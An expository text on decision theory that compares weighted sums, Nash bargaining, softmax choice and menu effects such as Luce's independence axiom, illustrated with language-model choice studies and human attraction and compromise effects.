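A bargain also depends on which decisions the parties settle at the same time. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine Jenny, who is equally confident in two moral theories and faces two choices. She can kill one person or let two die, and she can give money to reduce the risk of human extinction or to support homeless people. According to one theory, it matters most that she gives the money to reduce extinction risk, and killing one is slightly better than letting two die. According to the other, it matters most that she doesn't kill, and giving to homeless people is slightly better than reducing extinction risk.

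| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce extinction risk | (10, −10) | (9, 9) |
| Support homeless people | (−9, −9) | (−10, 10) |

If the theories bargain over each choice separately, with the worst options as the disagreement point, Jenny tosses a coin for each choice, and the expected value is 0 on both theories. If they bargain over both choices at once, they can trade, and the result is worth 9 on each theory. An equal-weight sum picks this (9, 9) combination whether the choices are taken separately or together.

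An experimenter can also look for a bargain by presenting two unrelated decisions separately and then together. If the agent chooses differently when they arrive together, with the same scores and no new information, a fixed sum over those scores can't fully explain its choices. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider this sensitivity a drawback of bargaining as a guide to action, because nobody can bundle every decision they will ever make. They tentatively conclude that a version of the weighted sum does better overall.

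### Softmax randomness is not a preference for lotteries

A system that uses the softmax rule also mixes its choices, but for a different reason. Fudenberg, Iijima and Strzalecki (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Revealed Perturbed Utility*, study agents that choose probabilities to maximise expected utility minus a cost that depends on those probabilities. Softmax is the case in which that cost is the negative of entropy, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are. In the additive model, the softmax probabilities therefore maximise

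sum over i of w_i × (expected score on value i) + entropy

where entropy is minus the sum of p × log p over the options. In the consultation, always picking A gives 2.2 with no entropy. An even split gives 2.00 + 0.69 = 2.69, and the 60/40 split that softmax produces gives 2.04 + 0.67 = 2.71, the highest possible total.

The entropy term rewards randomizing whether or not the values conflict. If two drafts both score (2, 2), softmax gives them equal probability, even though mixing them raises the score on neither value.

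Fudenberg and colleagues offer two readings of the formula. The agent may randomise deliberately, for example to hedge when it is unsure of its utility function, or it may make mistakes that would take effort to avoid. The formula is the same in both cases, so we can't tell from softmax odds alone which reading is right.

An experimenter can separate this randomness from a real preference by offering the coin toss as a third option. With equal weights, a weighted sum gives A, B and the toss a logit of 2 each, so softmax picks each a third of the time. If the logit is instead the logarithm of the Nash product, calculated from expected scores, the odds are 3 to 3 to 4, and the system picks the toss 40% of the time. Telling 40% from 33% reliably would take a few hundred trials. It would be easier to turn off the random sampling, so that the system always picks the option with the highest logit.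 The Nash-product system would then pick the toss every time, while a weighted-sum system with unequal weights would never pick it.

### Adding logits means averaging policies

Adding weighted scores also combines the policies that each value would follow alone. Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, describe the connection. Let P_i(a) be the probability of option a if only value i mattered, with a weight of 1. If the actual weights w_i sum to 1, the softmax choice is

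P(a) proportional to P_1(a)^w_1 × P_2(a)^w_2

which is a weighted geometric mean. On its own, honesty would lead the system to pick draft A 88% of the time, and kindness 12% of the time. The geometric mean with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 gives the familiar 60%.

Taking an ordinary average of the policies is the same as picking one value at random and choosing by that value alone. With only A and B available, this gives 58%, which is hard to distinguish from 60%. The two methods differ more clearly when draft C is also available. With equal weights, the geometric mean makes C the most likely choice, at 38%, because C does fairly well on both values. The ordinary average makes C the least likely, at 29%, because C is not the top choice on either value alone.

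Lee and colleagues ask when every part of such a combination does better than it would if it decided alone. They measure a part's welfare by the expected logarithm of the probability that its own policy assigns to the outcome. In the additive model, this is equivalent to comparing expected scores. With two possible outcomes, the parts can't both gain. In the consultation, for example, the expected honesty score is 2.2, compared with 2.76 if honesty alone decided. With three or more outcomes, both can gain. Suppose three drafts score (10, 10), (9, 0) and (0, 9) on the two values. If either value alone decided, the system would pick the first draft 73% of the time. With equal weights, it picks that draft 99% of the time, and both expected scores rise.

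This resembles a successful bargain, but both values already favoured the same draft, and combining them mostly reduced the randomness. The baseline is also demanding, since each part is compared with a case in which it has full control, and two values can't both have that. Lee and colleagues point out that any additive split of a network's logits counts as geometric pooling. One can therefore write the same network as a pool of two parts or two hundred, so the formula is not evidence that the parts are agents.

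### A bargain with constant weights

An additive network could nevertheless make the choices of a bargainer without changing its weights at all. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt observe that maximising the Nash product is the same as maximising a sum of logarithms. Suppose each value contributes the logarithm of its gain:

logit of a = log(u1(a) − d1) + log(u2(a) − d2)

The draft with the highest logit also has the highest Nash product. With a disagreement point of zero, the original A and B tie at log 3. After B improves to (1, 6), B leads by log 6 to log 3. Both weights stay at 1 throughout. But an observer who scored the drafts on the original scale would find that an extra point of honesty adds about 1/u1 to the logit, and would conclude that honesty's weight falls as honesty rises.

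Doubling a value's gains adds log 2 to every option's logit, which doesn't change the softmax output. But doubling the value's contribution to the logits squares its gain in the product, which gives the value more bargaining power. Amplifying the part of a network that carries kindness therefore wouldn't test whether the units matter. To test that, an experimenter would have to rescale the scores before the network takes the logarithm.

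The match with Nash holds only for choices among definite options. If the network evaluates a coin toss by averaging the two drafts' logits, the toss also gets log 3, so the network doesn't prefer it to either draft. To make Nash's choice among lotteries, the network would have to average the gains before taking the logarithm.

### Weights that follow cues

A sum with fixed weights cannot reverse the system's preference among the drafts from the consultation to the condolence message. A Nash bargain with a fixed disagreement point and fixed exponents cannot do so either, because the available gains are the same in both cases.

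A defender of the bargaining account could say that the disagreement point changes with the context. Perhaps the physician can read the full record anyway, so a failure to agree would be less bad for honesty, while the widow would get a standard condolence card, so it would be less bad for kindness. With equal exponents, the Nash bargain gives A a probability of 1/2 + (d1 − d2)/4, where d1 is the disagreement payoff for honesty and d2 the one for kindness. That probability is 60% if d1 is 0.4 higher than d2, and 40% if it is 0.4 lower.

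If that explanation is right, the difference between the contexts should disappear when the user tells the system in both contexts that the hospital will send the same standard card unless the system settles on a draft. If the difference remains, the defender can still let the exponents vary between the contexts. Exponents of (0.6, 0.4) in the consultation and (0.4, 0.6) in the condolence message, with a disagreement point of (1, 1), reproduce the 60% and 40%. But then the bargaining theory assumes the changing weights instead of explaining them.

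Proposals to treat shards as bargainers have the same gap. *Shard Theory* doesn't say what each of its negotiating shards would get if they failed to agree. *A framework and open questions for game theoretic shard modeling* is more specific, with an example of two shards whose bidding power depends on what the agent sees. One favours doughnuts and the other favours being thin. A doughnut in the room gives the doughnut shard 10 bids and the thinness shard 1, and a mirror reverses those numbers. The proposal leaves open whether bids from several cues add or multiply, and whether shards know each other's plans or can commit to a deal.

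A mirror doesn't change how many doughnuts the agent can eat or how thin it can become, so the shift in weights it causes fits neither a sum with fixed weights nor a bargain over those gains. A doughnut does change what is available, but its proposed effect on the weights is the opposite of the effect in Nash bargaining. In the drafts example, a kinder draft B lowered the implied weight on kindness, but here a doughnut raises the weight on doughnuts tenfold.

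Some bargains need neither numerical gains nor lotteries. *Reason-based choice* (De Clippel and Eliaz, 2012) models one person's decision as a bargain between two inner selves that only rank the options. An option's score with each self is the number of available options that self ranks below it. The rule compares options by the lower of their two scores and picks the highest. If only drafts A and B are available, and each scores 1 with one self and 0 with the other, they tie. When draft C is added, it scores 1 with both selves and wins. Such an agent has no preferences over lotteries, so the lottery test doesn't apply to it. But its choice changes only if the menu or the rankings change, so adding a phrase to the request that changes neither should have no effect.

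Such predictions are meaningful only if the number of selves is small. De Clippel and Eliaz cite work by Attila Ambrus and Kareen Rozen showing that, for a wide class of ways to combine selves, a model with enough of them fits any pattern of choice. A researcher who explains each surprising choice by adding another shard to the negotiation will eventually have a model that fits any pattern too.

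## Does a softmax policy keep its odds when options are added?

With the consultation's weights, the system picks draft A 60% of the time and draft B 40%. Draft C, the gentle but clear one, has a logit of 2.24 under the same weights. Adding it to the menu changes the probabilities to 37% for A, 25% for B and 38% for C, so A is still about one and a half times as likely as B.

The psychologist R. Duncan Luce's 1959 axiom, independence of irrelevant alternatives, requires the odds between two options to be the same on every menu that contains both. If a softmax policy violates this axiom within one context, the menu must be affecting the weights or something else in the logits.

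### What the condition requires

Write l(a, S) for the logit of option a on menu S. The softmax rule divides the exponential of every logit by the same total, and that total cancels when we divide one probability by another:

P(a from S) / P(b from S) = exp(l(a, S) − l(b, S))

So the odds stay the same exactly when the difference between the two logits does, even if a longer menu moves the logits themselves.

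A language model can therefore break Luce's condition even though its last step is softmax. Suppose the prompt lists all three drafts, and an engineer blocks the answer "C" after the network has computed its logits. The odds between A and B can't change. But if the engineer deletes draft C from the prompt, the network recomputes every logit from a different input. Its attention heads spread their weights over fewer sentences, and the architecture doesn't guarantee that the odds between A and B will stay the same.

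### Softmax as random utility

Economists often interpret softmax as the behaviour of an agent with random utility, who adds a random amount to each option's fixed score and picks the option with the highest total. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) shows that this holds exactly for a language model's choice of its next token, with the logits as the fixed scores.

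The random amounts must be independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, in which the chance of a draw below x is exp(−exp(−x)). Let e be the draw for option i, and let t = exp(−e). Then t has the density exp(−t), and the chance that every other option falls short of i is

exp(−t × sum over j ≠ i of exp(l_j − l_i))

Multiplying this by the density and integrating over all positive t gives

1 / (1 + sum over j ≠ i of exp(l_j − l_i))

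which is the softmax probability of i.

Researchers have to estimate the fixed scores from people's choices, but they can read the scores directly from an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download. The proof covers only one prompt at a time, though, so it doesn't show that the scores from a prompt with two options still apply when the prompt lists three.

### The red bus and the blue bus

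The economist Gérard Debreu objected to Luce's axiom in a 1960 review of Luce's book. Transport economists illustrate the objection with a commuter who drives half the time and takes a red bus half the time. A blue bus is then added that is identical except for its colour. Luce's axiom keeps the odds between the car and the red bus at 1 to 1, and the commuter presumably takes either bus equally often, so the probability of driving falls from 1/2 to 1/3, the same as for each bus. It would make more sense for the commuter to keep driving half the time and take each bus a quarter of the time.

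In the random-utility account, the error comes from giving the two buses separate random draws, although on a day when the commuter feels like taking a red bus, a blue one would do just as well.

The same thing happens to a softmax policy that scores each draft separately. If someone adds a copy of draft B with one comma changed, the chance of A in the consultation falls from 60% to 43%. Adding four copies lowers it to 23%. A user could therefore get kinder notes by padding the list with near-copies of the kind draft. A system that always takes the highest logit would still choose A, because adding copies of B wouldn't change which logit is highest.

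Amos Tversky proposed a rule in 1972 that avoids Debreu's problem. In elimination by aspects, the chooser selects one feature at random, with more important features more likely to come up, and drops every option that lacks it. The chooser repeats this until one option is left. If "car" and "bus" are equally important, the first step eliminates both buses half the time. Otherwise it eliminates the car, and the chooser picks between the buses by colour. The car is therefore chosen with probability 1/2 and each bus with probability 1/4.

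### Weights that vary at random

Context-dependent weights can produce the same pattern. Suppose half of an agent's decisions come from contexts in which it almost always picks A, and half from contexts in which it almost always picks B. Overall, it picks each half the time. If we add a copy of B, the agent still picks A half the time, but B and its copy now get a quarter each. The overall odds of A against B change from 1:1 to 2:1, even though the agent obeys Luce's condition within every context.

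Economists call an average of softmax policies with different weights a mixed logit. Daniel McFadden and Kenneth Train showed in 2000 that, under mild conditions, mixed logits can approximate any random-utility model as closely as we like. But they still satisfy regularity, the condition that adding an option never makes an existing one more likely. In each context, a new option adds a positive term to the softmax denominator and leaves the numerator unchanged, so the probability of every old option falls, and the average falls too if the mix of contexts stays the same.

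How far a mixture departs from Luce's condition depends on how decisive the agent is. With equal numbers of consultations and condolence messages, the system picks A and B equally often. Adding a copy of B gives 34% for A and 33% for each version of B, so the odds of A against the original B hardly change. If all the weights were ten times larger, the shares would be 49%, 26% and 26%, close to those of Debreu's commuter. If the system's choices were as noisy as they are with the original weights, an observer could easily miss a complete reversal of the weights.

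### Weights that depend on the menu

Regularity can fail when the weights depend on which options are available. Suppose a careless draft D scores 2 for honesty and 0 for kindness, so it is worse than A on both. If adding D draws attention to honesty and moves the weights from (0.6, 0.4) to (0.9, 0.1), the logits of A, B and D are 2.8, 1.2 and 1.8. The chance of choosing A rises from 60% to 64%, even though the agent now chooses D 23% of the time. Psychologists report similar effects in people.

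Regularity would also fail if adding D doubled both weights, leaving their ratio unchanged. The chance of A would rise to 63%, because the choice would be less random and A was already ahead. So a failure of regularity rules out a softmax policy with fixed logits, and any fixed mixture of such policies, but it doesn't show that the ratio of the weights has changed.

| What the menu and context change | Luce's condition | Regularity |
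|---|---|---|
| Neither changes the weights | Holds | Holds |
| Context changes the weights, the menu doesn't | Holds within a context, can fail on average | Holds if every menu has the same mix of contexts |
| The menu changes the weights | Can fail | Can fail |

Elimination by aspects can break Luce's condition but always satisfies regularity.

### When pooled records mislead

Suppose a hospital's records show a system choosing between drafts A and B for condolence messages, and among A, B and a copy of B for consultations. It picked A 40% of the time for the condolence messages and 43% of the time for the consultations. A's share was higher in the consultations because the weights changed with the purpose of the note, not with the menu. An analyst who ignored the purpose would wrongly conclude that adding a copy of B had made the system more likely to pick A, which would be a failure of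 regularity.

*Discovering Context Effects from Raw Choice Data* (Seshadri, Peysakhovich and Ugander, 2019) found strong evidence against Luce's condition in about 5,000 commuting choices and 3,000 shopping trips around San Francisco. *Choice Set Confounding in Discrete Choice* (2021) reports that regularity also fails in these data, so a fixed mixture of travellers who each obey Luce can't explain them. But travellers with different tastes also had different options, and the menu effects were no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounted for travellers' characteristics. In Expedia hotel bookings, menu effects remained significant after a similar correction.

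The safest test presents the same request with and without the extra option. Two studies from 2026 did this with AI systems.

### Twelve models choosing portfolios

Buchanan and Foster asked 12 language models to choose between two investment portfolios, given the expected return and standard deviation of each. The models had to reply immediately with a single letter. For the seven open-weight models, they recorded the logits. For the five commercial models, they mostly estimated the probabilities from repeated answers. They swapped the order of the portfolios to cancel any preference for the first or second position.

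When one portfolio had a higher return and a lower risk, every model gave it the higher probability every time. Buchanan and Foster call this monotonicity. It differs from regularity, which they didn't test.

They then added a third portfolio that was worse than both of the others on return and risk. If D is the resulting change in the log-odds between the original two, their independence index is

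2 / (1 + exp(|D|))

The index is 1 if the odds don't change and 0.54 if the log-odds change by 1. The average index ranged from 0.920 for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters down to 0.122 for Gemma 4 with 31 billion. If the log-odds had changed by the same amount in all of a model's comparisons, these averages would correspond to changes of about 0.16 and 2.7. A change of 2.7 multiplies or divides the odds by about 15.

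The index depends partly on how decisive a model is, because the same change in evaluation produces a larger change in log-odds when the logits are larger. Llama's smaller index therefore doesn't mean that it handled the third portfolio better than Gemma. Buchanan and Foster estimate that one unit of utility, roughly one percentage point of expected return, adds 1.48 to the logit in Gemma 4 but only 0.039 in Llama. Dividing the changes in log-odds by these figures gives about 1.8 units for Gemma and 4 for Llama, which reverses the order of the two models. This calculation is rough because the published indices are averages.

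In the same study, Buchanan and Foster trained three copies of the small Llama model to have the same attitude to risk but different scales, adding 1, 2 or 4 to the logit per unit of utility. The index was 0.95, 0.86 and 0.50 respectively, corresponding to changes in the log-odds of about 0.10, 0.29 and 1.11. The change more than doubled each time the scale doubled, which is more than magnifying the same error would produce. The copies with larger scales therefore also seem to have been more sensitive to the third portfolio.

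Training can reduce the problem. Buchanan and Foster penalised the small Llama model for several inconsistencies, including any change in the odds when a dominated portfolio was added. The index rose to 0.80 for a risk-averse target, from 0.59 with an earlier training method, and to 0.95 for a nearly risk-neutral target, from 0.36. The nearly risk-neutral model scored only slightly higher than the untrained model's 0.92, but its logits were about 26 times as sensitive to utility, so the result is much better than it looks from the scores alone.

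Buchanan and Foster suggest that a bias towards options in certain positions also makes the odds fragile. They measured that bias by offering each model two identical portfolios. The connection looks loose, since Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite scored 0.000 for treating identical portfolios alike but 0.802 for independence, while Gemma 2 scored 0.797 and 0.327. They do show convincingly that a model can rank portfolios sensibly and still have no stable strength of preference between them. The instability changes which portfolio the model favours only when the two are close. Their main results don't cover models that reason before answering.

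### Adding a label to a list

In *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) tested Jev, a commercial model that takes a text, a question and a list of options and returns a probability for each option. They registered their hypotheses in advance and made 299,463 calls to it. The tasks were to identify either the topic of a news story or what a customer wanted, such as help with a particular banking problem.

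For each text, Rajput and colleagues started with the correct label and the strongest wrong one, then added a third. They ran each list in different orders, and repeated the runs because Jev often gives slightly different answers to identical calls. Their main analysis used 647 texts for which both original labels were plausible.

In the two customer-service datasets, the typical change in log-odds between the original labels was between 0.20 and 0.52, after correcting for random variation. Even adding an unrelated news topic changed the log-odds by about 0.2, although the topic received at most 0.1% of the probability. A change of 0.3 would move a probability of 70% to about 63% or 76%. That seldom changes the top answer, but it matters to a business that acts automatically whenever a probability exceeds a threshold. The changes grew with the length of the list, reaching about 1 with 255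 labels, most of them unrelated to the task.

Some of the changes had a consistent direction. Adding a label similar to the wrong answer reduced that answer's probability and moved the log-odds towards the correct label by 0.10 on average. Adding an unrelated label had a smaller effect in the same direction, but only when the correct label was already ahead. A slight increase in the common scale of the logits would produce this smaller effect.

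Rajput and colleagues also added a paraphrase of the wrong answer, which is close to Debreu's second bus. The table shows the average probabilities and each rule's prediction, calculated from the averages before the paraphrase was added.

| | Correct label | Wrong label | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 66% | 34% | – |
| Luce's rule predicts | 49% | 26% | 26% |
| Elimination by aspects predicts | 66% | 17% | 17% |
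| Jev | 64% | 24% | 12% |

The correct label's share barely fell, much as elimination by aspects predicts. But that rule also predicts an even split between the two versions of the wrong answer, and the paraphrase got only a third of their combined share. Luce's rule fits slightly better than the table suggests. Averaging over texts with different odds has the same effect as averaging over contexts, so applying the rule to each text separately would predict somewhat more than 49% for the correct label.

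Comparing each text with itself avoids that problem. Luce's rule predicts no change in the log-odds between the correct label and the original wrong one. Elimination by aspects predicts an increase of log 2, or 0.69, because the wrong label loses half its share. The average increase was 0.37, about halfway between the two predictions. So neither rule describes Jev's choices, in which a paraphrase acts as a partial substitute for the original.

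### Scoring each option separately

If a network scores an option without seeing the others, they can't affect that score. Rajput and colleagues tried this by asking Jev a separate yes/no question about each label. The log of the ratio between two labels' "yes" probabilities then changed by at most about 0.02, however many labels they added, up to 128.

But choosing the label with the highest "yes" probability was 8.7 percentage points less accurate than giving Jev the whole list. With 128 labels, accuracy was 69% instead of 85%. This is probably because the other labels help clarify what each one means. For example, "card problem" could cover a lost card when it stands alone, but not when "lost card" is also on the list.

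Scoring options separately also brings back the red bus problem. Kev-4B, a smaller model, scores each label independently and then converts the scores into probabilities that sum to 1. Adding an unrelated or similar label hardly changed the model's odds, but adding a paraphrase of the wrong answer took a large share of the correct label's probability, nearly as much as Luce's rule predicts.

Breaking Luce's condition isn't always a fault. When the new option is a copy of an old one, or helps to explain what an old one means, the odds probably should change. A change is much harder to justify when the new option is unrelated to the others, such as a news topic added to a list of banking problems. To measure a system's weights on honesty and kindness, someone can have it score each draft in a separate prompt, but the resulting weights may not predict what it chooses when it sees all the drafts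 together.

### Learning menu effects from choices

An analyst can also let the logits depend on the menu and estimate how. With no restrictions, this needs a separate logit for every option on every menu, which can reproduce any choice probabilities at all. For ten options, that takes 4,097 independent numbers, compared with nine under Luce's condition. Seshadri and colleagues propose a model between these extremes, which needs 89. It gives each option x a logit equal to

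sum over the other options z on the menu of u(x, z)

where u(x, z) is the effect of z's presence on x.

They also give a more compact version, where u(x, z) is the dot product of a vector describing x and a vector describing the influence of z. If the first vector lists a draft's honesty and kindness, the other drafts' influence vectors add up to a pair of weights, one on honesty and one on kindness. This is the additive model with menu-dependent weights, except that each draft's weights leave out its own influence. Amos Tversky and Itamar Simonson proposed menu-dependent weights in 1993, but their analyst had to supply the features and the rule for the weights, whereas Seshadri and colleagues estimate both from choices.

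They tested it on a task in which people saw three nature photographs and picked the one least like the other two. A beach is the odd one out beside two mountains, but not beside a mountain and another beach, so fixed scores for the photographs can't explain these choices. Their model predicted new choices better than Luce's rule or a mixture of softmax policies.

Menu effects matter when inferring what people value from their choices. Developers often train language models on people's choices between pairs of replies, and commonly use softmax to turn those choices into a reward score for each reply. Seshadri and colleagues give an example of how this could fail. An agent choosing among *a*, *b* and *c* picks *a* 80% of the time and the others 10% each. But when it chooses between *a* and *b*, or between *a* and *c*, it picks *a* only 11% of the time.

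Fixed rewards fit the pairwise choices perfectly if b and c are each about 2.1 above a. With those rewards, the agent would pick a from all three options 6% of the time, but it picks a 80% of the time. Fitting only the three-way choices puts a 2.1 above the others. Each dataset fits Luce's rule on its own, but the two fits rank a in opposite positions relative to b and c.

Seshadri and colleagues prove that no amount of data from menus of a single size can identify their model. For example, adding the same amount to u(x, z) and u(z, x) leaves every pairwise choice probability unchanged but can change the model's predictions for larger menus. Choices from all menus of two different sizes are enough to identify the model, as long as at least one of those sizes is more than two and less than the full set. A developer who has collected pairwise comparisons could therefore check for menu effects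 by also asking people to choose among three replies.

The analyst also has to know which options the system had. *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences* (2019) points out that a choice from a menu of one option reveals nothing about preferences. If the hospital's log records only that the system sent draft B, the system may have put more weight on kindness, or B may have been the only draft it had.

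## How do shifts of attention between attributes change human choices?

People's choices can change when someone adds an option that hardly anyone picks. Psychologists and marketing researchers have found three main effects of this kind. They often explain them by saying that the new option changes how much attention people give each attribute, or feature on which options can be better or worse. In the running example, the attributes are honesty and kindness. Suppose a human doctor is choosing between the drafts.

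### Similarity, attraction and compromise

In the similarity effect, a new option takes more than its proportional share of choices from the options it resembles, as the blue bus takes passengers mainly from the red one. Amos Tversky tested elimination by aspects in 1972 with simple visual tasks, such as counting dots, and with harder choices between gambles or college applicants. According to Exploring Economics' *The Quirks of Human Decisions*, his rule predicted the harder choices best, but a standard rational model was better at predicting choices in the dot task. This makes sense if the effect comes from shifting attention between attributes, because the dots had only one attribute.

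In the attraction effect, by contrast, adding an option makes people more likely to choose the one it resembles. Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, gave 153 business students choices between cars, restaurants, beers, lotteries, camera film and television sets. In one problem, one six-pack of beer cost $1.80 with a quality rating of 50, and another cost $2.60 with a rating of 70. For some students they added a decoy, such as a $1.80 six-pack with a rating of 40. This decoy is clearly worse than the first beer but still cheaper than the second.

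Adding a decoy raised the share of the option that beat it by 9.2 percentage points on average, and the share rose in 18 of 24 cases. Only about 2% of choices went to the decoy. These results violate regularity, which Luce had described in 1977 as the only general property of choice probabilities that experiments hadn't refuted. When 93 of the students chose again two weeks later without the decoys, the share of the option that the decoy was meant to help fell only from 56% to 53%, perhaps because many students repeated their earlier answers.

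In the compromise effect, people choose an option more often when it lies in the middle of the range. Simonson (1989) tested this in *Choice Based on Reasons* with 372 students and five kinds of product. An option's share of choices was 17.5 percentage points higher on average when it was in the middle, and the difference was statistically significant in nine of eleven cases.

One of his tests asked students to choose between two calculator batteries. The first lasted 12 hours and had a 2% chance of corroding, and the second lasted 14 hours and had a 4% chance. When the list also showed an unavailable battery that lasted 10 hours and had no chance of corroding, 66% of students chose the 12-hour battery. When the unavailable battery instead lasted 16 hours and had a 6% chance, only 40% did. The majority preference reversed even though the two available batteries were the same in both cases.

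### Why changing the weights isn't enough

A change in the weights cannot explain all three effects, because no weighted sum of the listed scores can produce the compromise effect. Simonson showed some students three calculators, with 16, 24 and 32 functions and repair risks of 3%, 5% and 7%. The middle one got 45% of the choices, and the others got 26% and 29%.

Whatever weights a student puts on functions and repairs, the middle calculator's weighted sum is exactly halfway between the other two. If the logits are m − g, m and m + g, the softmax rule gives the middle one a probability of

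1 / (1 + exp(g) + exp(−g))

This is at most 1/3, and averaging over students with different weights can't raise it above 1/3 either.

If returns diminish, so that going from 16 to 24 functions is worth more than going from 24 to 32, the middle calculator can have the highest score. But diminishing returns alone can't explain the battery choices, because each battery would keep the same score whichever unavailable one was listed. The students must have judged the options partly by comparing them with others on the list.

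Simonson proposed that people look for reasons to justify their choices. A decoy gives them a reason to choose the option that beats it, and a middle option is easy to defend when they aren't sure which attribute matters more. He told some students that they might have to justify their choices to the class. The attraction effect was about 17 points larger for them than for students whose answers were confidential, but the compromise effect was only 2.6 points larger, which wasn't statistically significant. So the need for a reason seems to explain part of the attraction effect, but whether it explains the compromise effect is less clear.

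### Attention that switches from moment to moment

*Multialternative Decision Field Theory* (Roe, Busemeyer and Townsend, 2001) describes choice as a process that unfolds over time. At each moment, the chooser attends to one attribute and compares each option with the average of the others on that attribute. The difference, positive or negative, goes into a running total for that option. Attention moves between the attributes at random, and the chooser picks the first option whose total reaches a threshold.

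In this theory, an attribute's weight is the share of time that it gets attention. Suppose the doctor attends to honesty 60% of the time and to kindness 40% of the time, independently at each moment. Each moment on honesty moves draft A one step ahead of draft B, and each moment on kindness moves it one step back. If the doctor stops when either draft is k steps ahead, the chance of choosing A is

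1 / (1 + (0.4/0.6)^k)

That is 60% for k = 1, 69% for k = 2 and 88% for k = 5. A more patient doctor behaves like an agent with larger weights in the same ratio. Roe and colleagues show that the ordinary weighted sum is a special case of their full model, which also lets old evidence fade and options suppress each other.

Switching attention produces the similarity effect in the same way as randomly varying weights. A near-copy of draft B takes some of the choices B would win when attention is on kindness, but none of those draft A would win when attention is on honesty.

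The attraction effect needs something more. Suppose we add draft E, which is as honest as A but has no kindness, so it scores (3, 0).

| Doctor attends to | Change in A's total | Change in B's total | Change in E's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | +1 | −2 | +1 |
| Kindness | −0.5 | +2.5 | −2 |
| Average, with equal attention | +0.25 | +0.25 | −0.5 |

A and B still gain equally on average. The theory breaks the tie by subtracting a fraction of each option's total from the totals of similar options. E's total usually becomes negative, so subtracting a fraction of it raises A's total. If the fraction is 0.1 and E's total has fallen to −5, A gains 0.5 at the next step. B is too different from E to benefit much.

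The same suppression explains the compromise effect. The middle option resembles both extremes, so it suppresses both and both suppress it. Preferences for the two extremes therefore tend to rise together when preference for the middle option falls. The extremes split the choices made at those times, while the middle option rises alone and doesn't have to split its choices.

So in this theory the decoy helps A without changing the weights, because the doctor still attends to honesty and kindness half the time each. The theory also explains why people almost never choose a decoy, which is hard to explain with a softmax policy. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, A's logit is only 0.4 higher than E's, so softmax would pick E about two-thirds as often as A. With switching attention, E is almost never chosen because it is never ahead of A on either attribute.

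### Options that attract attention to their strengths

Other models let the decoy change the weights. In Sudeep Bhatia's model, from *Associations and the accumulation of preference* (2013), each option brings to mind the attributes associated with it, and attributes that come to mind more easily count for more in the preference. For example, a menu full of honest drafts would make people think about honesty and give it more weight.

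In a simplified version of this rule, each attribute's weight is proportional to its total score across the menu. With only A and B, honesty and kindness both total 4, so their weights are equal. Adding E raises honesty's total to 7 and leaves kindness's at 4, so the weights become 7/11 and 4/11. A then scores 2.27 and B scores 1.73. Adding draft E makes A more attractive because it draws attention to honesty, A's stronger attribute.

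*The Multiattribute Linear Ballistic Accumulator Model of Context Effects in Multialternative Choice* (Trueblood, Brown and Heathcote, 2014) explains all three effects differently. In its model, each option has a total that grows at a steady rate during a decision, and the first option to reach a threshold is chosen. The rate comes from comparing the option with each of the others separately. Small differences get more attention than large ones because similar values are harder to tell apart.

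Suppose a difference of size d counts as d × exp(−d), so that differences of 1, 2 and 3 count as 0.37, 0.27 and 0.15. The comparison between A and B adds nothing to either, because A's lead on honesty cancels its deficit on kindness. A beats E by 1 on kindness, which gives 0.37. B trails E by 2 on honesty and leads it by 3 on kindness, which gives −0.27 + 0.15 = −0.12, so A now grows faster than B.

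The similarity effect appears if an advantage gets more attention than a disadvantage of the same size. An option then gains from each rival that is very different from it. When the menu contains A, B and a copy of B, A has two such rivals, while each version of B has only one. The model explains the compromise effect with a curved scale, on which middling scores on both attributes are worth more than one high score and one low one.

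An investigator can't summarise this process with one weight for honesty and one for kindness, because A's small advantage over E in kindness gets a different weight from B's large one. Turner, Schley and colleagues, in *Competing theories of multialternative, multiattribute preferential choice*, also warn that researchers have rarely put the mechanisms in these models to rigorous quantitative tests. A model's ability to produce all three effects is therefore weak evidence for its mechanism.

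### What people look at

Eye-tracking gives more direct evidence about attention. In *Visual fixations and the computation and comparison of value in simple choice*, Krajbich, Armel and Rangel (2010) modelled how people compare two items while looking back and forth between them. The model discounts the value of whichever item the person isn't looking at. It matched the relationship between people's eye movements and their choices, including biases towards items they had looked at more.

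Suppose two snacks are each worth 3, and the one a person isn't looking at counts at 30% of its value. If the person looks at the left snack 60% of the time, its average contribution is 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 2.16, compared with 1.74 for the right snack. Looking longer at something unpleasant should lower its average contribution, because attention amplifies its negative value.

Brain imaging fits this account. *Overt visual attention modulates decision-related signals in the frontal cortex* reports that people were more likely to choose an option they looked at more. Gaze also amplified signals of accumulated value in the pre-supplementary motor area, and to some extent in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex.

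But people may also look at an option because they already like it. Pleskac (2023) describes the "gaze cascade", in which people become more likely to look at the item they are about to choose just before they decide. In *Fixation patterns in simple choice reflect optimal information sampling*, Callaway, Rangel and Griffiths (2021) calculated that people would learn the most useful information by looking at options that seem good but whose value is still uncertain. This policy accounts reasonably well for where people do look.

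Looking at an option is also different from attending to an attribute. If the doctor looks longer at draft A, both its honesty and its kindness count for more. To measure an attribute's weight with an eye-tracker, an experimenter would have to display honesty and kindness in separate places and check whether looking longer at honesty helps every draft in proportion to its honesty score.

### Rules that tie the weights to the menu

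Economists have proposed simpler rules that calculate the weights directly from the menu, but they disagree about whether a large spread of scores on an attribute makes it count for more or less.

In Botond Kőszegi and Adam Szeidl's focusing model, people give more weight to an attribute with a wider range, because large differences attract attention. In the relative thinking model of Benjamin Bushong, Matthew Rabin and Joshua Schwartzstein, a wider range reduces an attribute's weight, because it makes any given difference seem smaller. For example, a $10 saving feels smaller when prices run from $20 to $400 than when they run from $20 to $40.

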